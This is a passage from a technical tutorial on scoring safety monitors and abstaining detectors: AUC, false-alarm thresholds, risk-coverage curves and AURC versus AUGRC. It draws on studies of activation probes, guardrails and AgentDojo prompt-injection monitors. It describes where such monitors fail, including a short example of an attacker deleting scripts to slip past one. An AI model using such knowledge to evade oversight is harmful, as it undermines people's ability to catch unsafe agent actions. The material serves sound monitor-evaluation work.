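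- 2/5 = 0.40 if an abstention counts as a clearance.
- 2/3 = 0.67 if abstentions drop out.
- (2 + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.60 if an abstention counts as half a flag.

With a threshold of 0.5, the first rule clears the case and the other two flag it. The rules also rank cases differently, so they can give different AUCs:

| Flags / clears / abstentions | Abstentions as clears | Abstentions dropped | Abstentions as half-flags |
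|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 / 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 / 2 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 / 0 / 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |

Dropping the abstentions gives a case with one flag and four abstentions the same score as a case that all five detectors flag. It gives no score to a case on which all five abstain, and such cases can easily be left out of the AUC. Counting each abstention as half a flag gives the first three cases the same score.

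The system can also abstain when the missing votes would decide the outcome. If an alarm requires three flags out of five, the system flags any case with at least three. It clears a case if the total would be below three even if every abstention were a flag, and it abstains on the rest. With two flags and two abstentions, the total could be anywhere from two to four, so the system abstains and the fallback action applies.

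In principle, each vote multiplies the odds of harm by its likelihood ratio. For the running example's detector, that ratio is 23.3 for a flag, 2.0 for an abstention and 0.11 for a clearance. If the five voters were independent copies of this detector and 10% of cases were harmful, as in the test set, the case above would have a 97% chance of being harmful. Even five abstentions would raise the chance to 78%. But real voters often share code and training data. If all five abstain because they can't open the same corrupted file, multiplying the odds five times counts one event as five pieces of evidence.

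### Ensemble members that fail silently

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) found shared failures of this kind in a system they had built and deployed. The system runs three detectors of AI-generated images, one of them in three versions, and feeds the five scores to another model, which outputs the probability that the image is AI-generated.

In an early version, a detector that failed to read an image returned a score of 0, which the second model took as a confident verdict of "real". Singh and colleagues replaced the zeros with missing values, but they had never trained the second model on missing values. These are some of its outputs:

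| Input | Scores that reached the second model | Probability of "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a single pixel | 0.019 (four missing) | 0.9985 |
| Image of 4,096 by 3 pixels | 0.282 and 0.225 (three missing) | 0.9991 |
| Test input with no scores | none (five missing) | 0.9995 |
| Test input with five zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0006 |

In the first two rows, the score from every working detector favoured "real", but the system predicted the opposite with near certainty. It did warn that some detectors had given no score. In normal use, the system returns an error if all five scores are missing, so the third row only shows how the second model treats missing values.

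The three versions of one detector failed together both times because they share the code that prepares the image. Tests that delete scores independently at random miss this problem. In a refitted version of the second model, deleting a quarter of the scores at random lowered the AUC only from 0.999 to 0.958.

Two simple rules outside the second model prevent both errors. One abstains unless there are scores from at least two different detector designs, which prevents the error on the single pixel. The other averages the scores that did arrive, which gives 0.25 for the narrow image.

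An ordinary test set would not have exposed the fault. No detector failed on any of the 2,080 images in the two test sets, so Singh and colleagues made 14 awkward files by hand. These files show that the failure can happen, but not how often.

The same study shows that a monitor can have a high AUC and still have a bad alarm threshold. On 2,000 pictures of faces, the maximum of the five scores had an AUC of 0.963, but only 72% of its verdicts were right at a threshold of 0.5. One detector gave many real photographs a high score, and a single high score raises the maximum. The mean had an AUC of 0.991 and was right 87% of the time at the same threshold. The AUCs may be inflated, because the real and generated images had different compression settings and a program could have separated them by reading the file headers.

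### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao's main subject is probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, for example to predict what the model will do next. The audit tests whether probes with a high AUC are good enough to raise alarms. In each of four settings, Gao used separate benign units to set thresholds for false-alarm rates of at most 5% and 10%, then measured the results on a test set. These are the results for monitors that combine a probe with the text visible at that moment:

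| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUC | Detection at the 5% setting | Detection at the 10% setting | Actual false alarms at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
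| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had set a minimum detection rate of 80%, and no monitor reached it. The probes still helped in the first two settings. At the 5% setting, adding activations to the text raised detection from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR.

On AgentDojo, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. The agent behaves differently from run to run, so Gao collected ten attempts at each case and treated each set of ten as one unit. A secondary monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But at the 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once, and at the 10% setting it caught four.

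An AUC of 0.92 is consistent with such a result. An ROC curve that stays at 0% detection until the false-alarm rate reaches 5%, then jumps to 100%, has an AUC of 0.95. An AUC of A guarantees a detection rate of at least (A − 1 + α)/α at a false-alarm rate of α. With A at 0.92 and α at 5%, that bound is negative, so the AUC does not guarantee any detection at that false-alarm rate.

The AUC is also calculated over single attempts, whereas the detection rate is calculated over cases, with a threshold that must be higher than the score of every safe attempt in about 95% of the cases that contain one. With only 38 cases to detect, catching none is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

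At the 10% setting, the main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao had set its threshold on 100 other cases, with 95% confidence that the rate would be below 9%. If both groups had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test cases therefore probably came from a different distribution, so calibrating on more cases like the original 100 would not have fixed the false alarm rate.

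When Gao recalibrated the text-only monitor for different numbers of attempts per unit, the share of harmful units it detected at the 5% setting fell from 36% with one attempt to 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. These figures come from small and changing sets of cases. They also aren't ordinary true- and false-positive rates, because 31 of the 82 cases contained both safe and unsafe attempts and counted in both groups. A single case could therefore produce both a detection and a false alarm.

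Gao presents the four settings as case studies, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail in general. The AgentDojo test covered one agent model and one type of attack, and it included 38 harmful cases, two fewer than Gao had required in advance. Gao had seen earlier results for Models Under Pressure and LASR. The audit does not measure the cost of reviews or wrongly stopped tasks. Its ten-attempt results apply only to systems that retry a task.

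### How many benign units a threshold needs

If a threshold is set so that 5% of a benign sample exceeds it, the true false-alarm rate can still be above 5%. When Tong and colleagues set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, the true rate was below 5% only about half the time. They instead pick a stricter threshold, so that the true rate has only a small chance δ of exceeding the limit α, and Gao adopts this method.

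The strictest threshold that a sample can supply is its highest benign score. With a limit of 5%, this threshold is too low only if all n benign units happened to come from the lower-scoring 95% of the benign population. The chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 units and 4.8% for 59. Certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence therefore takes 59 benign units. The general formula is

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

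At the same confidence, a 10% limit needs 29 units and a 1% limit needs 299. The units must be independent, so 59 steps from the same task count as one unit. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that this minimum applies to the benign units set aside for choosing the threshold, not to the training data. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee any detection rate. With exactly 59 units, one benign task with an unusually high score could push the threshold above the scores of most attacks.

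On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent benign units. The probe had an AUC of 0.874, but no threshold qualified even at the 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm and detected nothing. Gao therefore reports that the monitor has no valid threshold and does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, offer a choice between two guarantees. Their monitor scores a language model's output as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time the safety score drops below a threshold. They define the false-alarm rate per sequence, so it already takes account of all the steps. Their stronger guarantee resembles Gao's. The weaker one limits the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration samples that one might have drawn. It accepts a threshold if

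n/(n + 1) · (false-alarm rate on n safe sequences) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit

If the calibration sample contains no false alarms, a 5% limit requires only 19 safe sequences. Under this rule, Gao's 23 units would have been enough for the monitor to raise alarms, but there would have been a 31% chance (0.95²³) that its true false-alarm rate was above 5%. An operator may accept that risk if they can correct the threshold later, but probably shouldn't if they are about to block thousands of customers.

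Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, and false alarms stayed within the limits. In the mathematical tests, alarms for wrong solutions came about halfway through the solution. A more complex method, the e-valuator, caught somewhat more wrong solutions but took much longer to detect them. AUC does not measure this delay, because the lowest safety score in a sequence is the same whether it comes at the first step or the last. Evaluating a monitor meant to stop harm in progress therefore also requires a measure of delay.

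The quality of the scores greatly affected detection. With the limit on false alarms at 30%, a model trained to check reasoning detected more than 90% of the wrong solutions from one small model, while the small model's own word probabilities detected about half. Schirmer and colleagues' method can also limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but a low limit on misses causes many false alarms.

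Their guarantees assume that the calibration sequences resemble those in use, an assumption that apparently failed on AgentDojo. A sequence may also be smaller than the unit that matters to the operator. If an agent produces ten sequences for one request, a 5% false-alarm rate per sequence can compound just as a per-step rate can.

### Partial AUC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Full AUC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, although few operators could live with even 30%. *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022), a survey, describes partial AUC, which covers only a chosen range of false-alarm rates. If TPR(u) is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of u, and β is the highest rate the operator would accept, then

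partial AUC = ∫₀^β TPR(u) du

Dividing by β turns this into the average detection rate over the accepted range. A simpler alternative is to report the detection rate at β.

The two measures can rank detectors differently. If the example detector flagged one in five of its abstentions at random, it would have 74% detection at 5% false alarms, compared with 80% for the binary detector from earlier sections. But the example detector already catches 70% at a false-alarm rate of 3%, and its average detection rate between 0% and 5% false alarms is 50%, compared with 40% for the binary detector. An operator whose false-alarm limit is fixed at 5% should compare detection rates at 5%. Partial AUC, which reflects the average over the range, is more useful if the limit is undecided or may shrink.

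Gao's LASR results show that choosing a monitor by full AUC can go wrong, because full AUC and detection can move in opposite directions. When Gao trained a version of the probe to maximize partial AUC for false-alarm rates up to 10%, full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The experiment is weak evidence for training monitors this way, because Gao had already looked at the test results and a similar version for the 5% setting lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

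Partial AUC can still give credit for performance that nobody would accept. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) proposes adding a minimum detection rate and counting only the area above it. Suppose the limit on false alarms is 10% and the minimum detection rate is 60%:

| Monitor | Detection below 4% false alarms | Detection from 4% to 10% | Partial AUC | Area above 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
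| A | 10% | 85% | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| B | 55% | 75% | 0.067 | 0.009 |

Monitor B has the higher partial AUC because it does much better at very low false-alarm rates. But neither monitor reaches 60% detection at those rates. An operator who needs at least 60% would have to accept a false-alarm rate of 4% or more, and monitor A is better at all of those rates.

For a monitor about to be deployed, detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is usually the clearest of these measures. The evaluator should choose the threshold on separate data and report the false-alarm rate that this threshold produced on the test set. The report should also give the number of harmful and benign units, because "none of 38" is more informative than "0%".

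The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the share of units that are harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a combined monitor from Naagarajan and Streif catches 63% of failed runs. If 5% of runs fail, 25% of its alarms are correct, but if 1% fail, only 6% are. Naagarajan and Streif recommend choosing the threshold based on how many alarms a team can handle.

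## Error rates against the share of cases decided

Researchers who study abstaining classifiers tend to plot an error rate against coverage, the share of cases that the classifier decides, because an ROC curve has no axis for coverage. This works for any classifier that attaches a confidence to its answers, with any number of classes. But the plot combines misses and false alarms in one error rate, which is a problem for monitors because most of their inputs are harmless.

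### Two error rates

Suppose a detector reads N cases. Let dᵢ be 1 if it decides case i and 0 if it abstains. Let eᵢ be 1 if its verdict on the case is wrong, or would have been wrong had it given one, and 0 otherwise. Then:

selective risk = Σ eᵢdᵢ / Σ dᵢ

generalized risk = Σ eᵢdᵢ / N

For the running example, these are the earlier figures of 37/890 (4.2%) and 37/1,000 (3.7%). Generalized risk always equals selective risk multiplied by coverage.

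Selective risk is the chance that a verdict the detector gives is wrong. Generalized risk is the chance that a new case will be both decided and decided wrongly. Needless abstentions raise selective risk but leave generalized risk unchanged. If the example detector also abstained on 400 of the benign cases it now clears correctly, its selective risk would rise to 37/490, or 7.6%, while its generalized risk would stay at 3.7%. Because extra abstentions can never raise generalized risk, it means little unless coverage is reported with it.

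### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

To draw the risk-coverage curve, an evaluator records the verdict the detector would give on every case, along with its confidence in that verdict. The evaluator sorts the cases from most to least confident, accepts only the first, and calculates the selective risk. They repeat the calculation for the first two cases, the first three, and so on up to all N. Finally, they plot each selective risk against the share of cases accepted. For a detector that outputs a probability of harm p, the confidence is usually the larger of p and 1 − p, so the curve is based on the symmetric abstention rule, which suits tasks where false alarms and misses are equally bad.

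The six counts of the running example give only one point on this curve, at 89% coverage and 4.2% risk. The risk at full coverage depends on what the detector would do if it had to decide the 110 cases it left undecided. It is 5.7% if the detector would clear them all and 12.7% if it would flag them all.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average of the N selective risks:

AURC = (1/N) · Σ R(k), for k from 1 to N

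where R(k) is the selective risk after accepting the k most confident verdicts. A lower AURC is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk one would expect if someone picked the required coverage at random, with every level equally likely.

The proof mentioned earlier explains why one curve can serve different operators. The best rule is a cutoff α on the expected loss of a verdict, whether an operator sets a penalty for abstaining, caps the selective risk or requires a minimum coverage. With a penalty, α equals the penalty. With a cap on selective risk, α can be higher than the cap, because very safe verdicts offset some riskier ones in the average. With a minimum coverage, α is set so that the required share of cases receives a verdict. If many verdicts have an expected loss of exactly α, as can happen when a detector has only a few distinct scores, the rule may have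 to accept a random subset of them.

All these operators therefore need a detector that orders its verdicts well by expected loss. They then pick different points along that ordering. The proof assumes that the expected losses are known, but a real detector's confidence only estimates them. The proof also doesn't show that the area under the curve summarizes the ordering well, which is the main point of dispute.

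### How much one confident error counts

Traub and colleagues object to averaging selective risk over coverage levels. Selective risk is computed only over the cases the detector has chosen to decide, and that set changes at every point on the curve. At low coverage, the set contains so few cases that a single error dominates the error rate. They propose instead averaging generalized risk, which always has all N cases in its denominator, and call the result the area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC).

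Four predictions, one of them wrong, are enough to show the difference. The table averages each risk over the four coverage levels.

| Confidence rank of the error | Selective risk at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% coverage | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Second | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.271 | 0.188 |
| First | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.521 | 0.250 |

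Moving the error from last place to first raises AURC from 0.06 to 0.52 and AUGRC from 0.06 to 0.25. Each step up the ranking adds the same amount to AUGRC, but the step from second place to first accounts for more than half of the increase in AURC.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight that AURC gives to each error. If a share G of all cases have confidence no higher than the error's, the error's weight is −ln(1 − G). An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, or 6.6 times as much. In AUGRC, the weight is G, because the error is among the accepted verdicts at a share G of the coverage levels. An error at the 99th percentile therefore counts about twice as much as one at the median.

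Traub and colleagues' main test of a summary metric is monotonicity. If a classifier becomes more accurate, or its confidence becomes better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the other property stays the same, the metric should improve. They measure the separation by AUROC_f, the chance that a random right prediction has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Here are two invented monitors that each judge ten cases:

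| Monitor | Confidence ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC_f | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.110 |
| B | 4, 5 and 7 | 70% | 0.48 | 0.242 | 0.170 |

Monitor B is less accurate than monitor A, and its confidence scores are slightly worse at separating wrong verdicts from correct ones. It still has the better AURC because monitor A's most confident verdict happens to be wrong.

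Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained with a method called Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC_f than one that used Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. Just four of the Deep Gamblers classifier's 446 errors produced the peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage. Both classifiers made their most confident errors on photographs that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few labelling mistakes may be enough to reverse a ranking by AURC. Safety benchmarks are also vulnerable to this, because people often disagree about whether a message is harmful.

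Still, AURC's ranking of the two invented monitors is reasonable for an operator who will work at low coverage. Among their three most confident verdicts, or 30% of the total, monitor B makes no errors and monitor A makes one. AURC's large weight on confident errors makes little sense for an operator who needs verdicts on 90% of cases, and neither area closely matches that operator's needs. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverage levels are irrelevant. An operator who already knows the required coverage can read the risk at that level.

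### Deriving AUGRC from accuracy and ranking

AUGRC has a formula that separates the two things it measures:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ · (1 − acc)²

where acc is the accuracy at full coverage. To derive it, draw two cases at random and use the confidence of the second as the threshold. Because the second case is random, every coverage level is equally likely. The average generalized risk is therefore the chance that the first case is wrong and has a higher confidence than the second. There are two ways for this to happen:

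- The first case is wrong and the second is right, which has probability (1 − acc) · acc. The wrong one then has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC_f. Multiplying the two gives the first term.
- Both cases are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)². By symmetry, the first has the higher confidence half the time, which gives the second term.

Traub and colleagues also explain the formula as the chance that, of two random cases, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. That chance is twice the formula's value because it ignores the order of the two cases.

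For the four predictions above, the formula gives 0.03 and 0.22, while the plain average gives 0.06 and 0.25. The plain average is higher by (1 − acc)/(2N) because, in a finite list, an error also counts at the threshold set by its own confidence. The difference is negligible with thousands of cases.

If the confidence is random, AUROC_f is one half and AUGRC is half the error rate. If every wrong answer has a lower confidence than every right one, only the second term of the formula remains. Suppose the example detector would clear its 110 undecided cases if forced to decide, and its abstentions are the only information about its confidence. Its accuracy is then 94.3% and its AUROC_f is 0.63, so its AUGRC is 2.2%. Random confidence would give 2.9%, and a perfect ordering would give 0.2%. The abstentions therefore achieve only about a quarter of the possible improvement over random confidence.

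### The benchmark and later work

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC, to see whether the choice of metric matters in practice. The top three methods differed between the metrics on five of the six datasets. They repeated the ranking on 500 resampled versions of each test set, and most of the differences between methods held up under each metric, so chance in the test data is unlikely to explain the disagreement. They tuned some settings separately for each metric in the main comparison, but they report substantial differences with identical settings too. The benchmark doesn't show that methods with better AUGRC serve users better, because that would require knowing the coverage and costs in a particular use.

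Later papers have continued to use AURC. Zhou and colleagues report the criticism without answering it. They aim instead to train classifiers directly to reduce AURC, and they make this practical by writing it as a weighted error rate, with weights that average 1 and are larger for more confident cases. They also prove that the usual estimate of AURC from a finite sample is generally biased, though it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

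*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier's accuracy-coverage curve (the risk-coverage curve turned upside down) with that of an ideal version that accepts all its right answers before any wrong ones. A classifier with 94.3% accuracy could reach 94.3% coverage without an error. The example detector, again assuming that it would clear its undecided cases, makes 37 errors by 89% coverage, so its entire selective risk of 4.2% comes from imperfect ordering. The area between the two curves is called excess AURC. Researchers introduced it to isolate the quality of the ranking, but Traub and colleagues note that it still varies with the classifier's overall accuracy.

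Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to several sources, including cases that no one could classify reliably, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples and changes in the data. They found that recalibrating confidence by only stretching or compressing the scale does little to close the gap, because it hardly changes the order of the cases. To improve the risk-coverage curve, a developer needs a confidence score that orders the cases differently. Recalibration still helps an operator who sets thresholds from prices, because those thresholds depend on the probabilities themselves.

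### When harm is rare

AURC and AUGRC both start from a single error rate, which is a bigger problem for monitors than the choice between them. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 cases are harmful. A monitor that clears everything has a coverage of 100% and a risk of 1%. If the example detector keeps its earlier rates within each class, it flags seven of the ten harmful cases but makes about 31 errors on 899 decided cases. Its selective risk is 3.4%, more than three times that of the monitor that clears everything.

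A second monitor abstains on all ten harmful cases and clears the other 990. It never flags anything, so whether the system stops any harm depends entirely on the fallback action. The monitor's selective risk and generalized risk are both zero, at 99% coverage, whatever that action is.

The areas under the curves have the same weakness. If the monitor that clears everything is least confident about the ten harmful cases, its AUGRC is 0.00005 by the formula above, which is almost perfect. A monitor that flags all ten harmful cases but also raises 30 false alarms has an accuracy of 97%, so its AUGRC is at least 0.00045, even with a perfect ordering.

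Penalizing misses more than false alarms solves part of the problem. Risk can be an average penalty instead of an error rate, and Traub and colleagues require a good metric to support other error measures. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, the monitor that clears everything has a generalized risk of 1.0 per case, compared with 0.4 for the example detector. But the monitor that abstains on every harmful case has zero risk under any penalties, because it makes no errors.

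### Separate rates for each class

Splitting the running example by true class, with the original 100 harmful and 900 benign cases, shows what the combined rate hides:

| | Harmful | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Errors as a share of decided cases | 12.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Errors as a share of all cases | 10% | 3% | 3.7% |

When the example detector decides a harmful case, it is wrong one time in eight. Its selective risk is much lower, at 4.2%, because 810 of the 890 decided cases are benign. If harm became rarer but the harmful and benign cases didn't change in character, the last column would change but the first two would not.

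*Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) proposes plotting precision and recall, calculated on accepted cases only, against the share of cases accepted. These curves focus on the class of interest. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for the detection rate. At its current thresholds, the example detector would have a precision of 70/97 (72%) and a recall of 70/80 (87.5%) at a coverage of 89%. Its accuracy at the same point is 96%.

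The several datasets used to test the curves include hormone measurements from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. As the confidence threshold rose and the classifier accepted fewer cases, accuracy rose while precision and recall eventually fell. A clinic looking only at accuracy would have concluded that a stricter threshold made the classifier more trustworthy, even though it was becoming worse at identifying cancer among the patients it classified. Accuracy and precision behaved alike when the classifier accepted at least 80% of patients. The values at low acceptance rates are based on few patients, since only 45 had malignant tumours.

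The recall-reject curve can also mislead, because it counts only accepted cases. A monitor that abstains on every harmful case has an undefined recall of 0/0, and one that flags a single harmful case and abstains on the rest has a recall of 100%. Dividing by all harmful cases, as in the running example's 70/100, fixes this. Plotting coverage separately for harmful and benign cases shows how often the monitor abstains on each.

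An operator can also choose thresholds that limit the error rate in each class. The upper threshold is set so that the detector flags at most, say, 3% of benign cases, and the lower one so that it clears at most 10% of harmful cases. The detector abstains on cases in between. Jing Lei proposed this kind of class-specific error control in 2014. These limits give the thresholds in the running example, where the detector must abstain on 20% of harmful and 10% of benign cases to meet both limits. An operator who could tolerate false alarms on 13% of benign cases would need no abstentions, because flagging everything above the lower threshold would satisfy both limits.

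This approach doesn't require knowing the share of harmful cases in service, but it does need enough labelled examples of each class. By the earlier calculation for false alarms, certifying with 95% confidence that a detector clears no more than 5% of harmful cases takes at least 59 independent harmful cases. A detector that abstains on every case meets any pair of error limits, which is another reason to report the abstention rate for each class.

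### A risk-coverage curve for guardrail decisions

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) applies risk-coverage curves to guardrails that output only a verdict. The paper, from Microsoft, addresses services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' messages, so nobody can check whether the guardrail was right. A second model reads the message and the guardrail's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system abstains, and it could pass the case to a stronger and more expensive model.

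The tests covered three guardrails and 13 public datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary messages. For each dataset, the second model was trained on the other 12, to imitate the move from a laboratory to unfamiliar traffic. Without a useful ranking, AURC equals the guardrail's error rate, which was between 0.33 and 0.44. The best second model for each guardrail lowered AURC to between 0.17 and 0.22.

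The curves also show how much traffic an operator could leave to the guardrail. With the best second model, the operator could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of the guardrail's decisions at an error rate of 15% among those kept, and 23.8% to 36.1% at an error rate of 10%. At the 10% rate, roughly two thirds to three quarters of all messages would need another decision-maker.

A lower AURC didn't always mean that a model was useful for abstention. One version of the second model received only a scrambled numerical representation of each message, for services where even a program may not read the text. It reduced AURC by 18% to 35%, but at an error rate of 10%, it kept only 14.4% of one guardrail's decisions and less than 2% of the other two's. Its ranking separated broad groups of messages but was too coarse to identify a large set of safe verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that AURC can't be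 the only metric for choosing a model.

What an operator can learn from the study's curves is limited, partly because they combine both kinds of error. Averaged over the datasets, the guardrails missed 46% to 59% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of benign ones. The errors that remain at 10% risk could therefore be mostly missed harmful messages. The curves don't show whether they are, but separate curves for harmful and benign messages would.

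Faulkner and colleagues also read the operating points from labeled test results. A company that can't inspect its traffic would have to choose the threshold on other data. It couldn't rely on the second model's stated probabilities either, since the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was at least 20 percentage points.

Each curve pools all 13 datasets, some of which contain only attacks or only ordinary messages. If a guardrail does much worse on one dataset than on another, a second model can lower the AURC just by recognising which kind of material it is given. That ability would help in a service that receives a similar mixture, but less in one that mainly receives one kind.

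### When a system decides nothing

At the left edge of the risk-coverage plot, coverage is zero and selective risk is undefined (0/0). In *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sorts snapshots of a Windows computer's memory into likely malicious, likely benign, and cases for a human analyst. They tested it on 43 snapshots, 25 labelled as infected and 18 as benign. The main version, which combines several scores into one, gave no verdict on any of them, so its coverage was zero.

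The system still decided nothing when Chudasama and colleagues switched off all the safeguards that could trigger an abstention. Of the 43 snapshots, 41 had a combined score in the middle band reserved for analysts, and the system labelled the other two "anomalous unknown". The system measures how much a snapshot resembles known infections and how much it resembles clean machines, but the two measures rose and fell together, so the difference between them carried little information. Moving the thresholds would have produced verdicts, but probably poor ones, because that difference had an AUC of only 0.60.

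Researchers differ on how to score a system that decides no cases. Franc and colleagues define selective risk only when coverage is above zero, so the system has no score. Rabanser and Papernot set selective accuracy to zero, which makes selective risk 100%, the worst possible value. Generalized risk is 0/43, or zero, the best possible value. An evaluator who averages results over several datasets has to choose a convention, and the software may already have one built in. As with the monitor that never alarms, the clearest result to publish is the plain count, here 0 of 43 cases decided.

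A second version of the system, based on a single classifier, decided 41 of the 43 snapshots. It missed 14 infected snapshots and raised 5 false alarms, for a selective risk of 46.3% (19/41). It detected 11 of the 25 infected snapshots, or 44%. Because most of the snapshots are labeled infected, calling all 43 malicious would have given a lower risk of 41.9% (18/43). A trivial policy can therefore beat a detector on overall risk when harm is common, too.

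These figures measure agreement with labels that nobody had independently verified. Snapshots taken before the malware was released counted as benign, but a set of standard forensic rules found suspicious signs in all 18 of them. Chudasama and colleagues don't conclude that the machines were infected, since legitimate security software can leave similar traces.

They also ran two simple models on a much larger public collection, CIC-MalMem-2022, with 58,596 records. The combined models decided 99.9% of the records with a selective risk of 0.1%, so the risk-coverage curve was almost ideal. This was because the benign records came from busier computers, and the average number of software libraries loaded per process separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.997. The models' confidence was justified for telling these two groups apart, but it does not show that they could recognise malware on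 another machine.

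## Giving credit for abstentions that the evidence supports

A detector's risk-coverage curve improves when it withholds verdicts that would have been wrong, but the curve doesn't show whether anyone could have reached a sound verdict from the same evidence. A detector that abstains because a log file is missing may have the same curve as one that abstains because it reads log files badly. The operator should look for the missing file in the first case and for a better detector in the second.

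### Unsure detectors and unsettled cases

An abstention is warranted if the available evidence does not settle the case, regardless of the detector's confidence. Low confidence and unsettled evidence often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose a coding agent runs a script and then deletes it. If 99% of deleted scripts have been harmless in the past, a monitor can clear the case with 99% confidence and will nearly always be right, even though the evidence doesn't show what this script did. Suppose instead that the script is still there and plainly erases a database, but the monitor can't interpret the programming language. Its confidence is low and abstaining is sensible, although a competent reader could settle the case in a minute.

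Metrics based on confidence credit the monitor for abstaining on the unfamiliar language, because its verdict would probably have been wrong. They give no credit for abstaining on the deleted script. If the monitor clears that case and the script was harmless, they count the lucky guess as a success.

An operator may reasonably argue that the guess was a good decision. With the earlier penalties (100 for a miss and 2 for an abstention), clearing a case with a 1% chance of harm has an expected penalty of 1, which is less than the penalty for abstaining. But the chance of harm may not stay that low, because an attacker who learns that the monitor clears cases with deleted scripts will start deleting them. Someone who later reads "clear" may also think that the monitor checked the script. Scoring by evidence is most useful where detectors face attackers, or where people read a verdict as a report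 of what the detector found.

### Adding an "undetermined" label

To credit warranted abstentions, the test set needs a third reference label for cases that the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose reviewers see only the evidence that the running example's detector had, and label 100 of the 1,000 cases "undetermined":

| Reference label | Flag | Clear | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence shows harm | 64 | 5 | 6 | 75 |
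| Evidence shows no harm | 23 | 758 | 44 | 825 |
| Undetermined | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| All | 97 | 793 | 110 | 1,000 |

Four rates describe the abstentions:

- Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that are warranted: 60/110, or 55%.
- Abstention recall is the share of undetermined cases on which the detector abstains: 60/100, or 60%.
- The over-commitment rate is the share of undetermined cases that get a verdict: 40/100, or 40%.
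- The over-abstention rate is the share of settled cases on which the detector abstains: 50/900, or 5.6%.

Abstaining on all 1,000 cases would give a recall of 100% and an over-commitment rate of 0%, but a precision of only 10% and an over-abstention rate of 100%. Recall and over-commitment therefore need to be reported with either precision or over-abstention.

Suppose that 25 of the undetermined cases later turn out to be harmful and 75 benign, and that 31 of the detector's 40 verdicts on them were right. Ordinary scoring counts those 31 as successes. If the detector had abstained on all 40, its share of correct verdicts would have fallen from 85.3% to 82.2%, but its agreement with the three reference labels would have risen from 88.2% to 92.2%. These counts also give the two numbers that were unknown in the dispute over firearm comparisons, 50 abstentions on settled cases and 31 lucky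 guesses. The error rate is then 11.8%.

A weak detector is right to abstain on cases it can't classify reliably, but these still count as over-abstentions because a better detector would have decided them. A low over-abstention rate therefore partly reflects skill.

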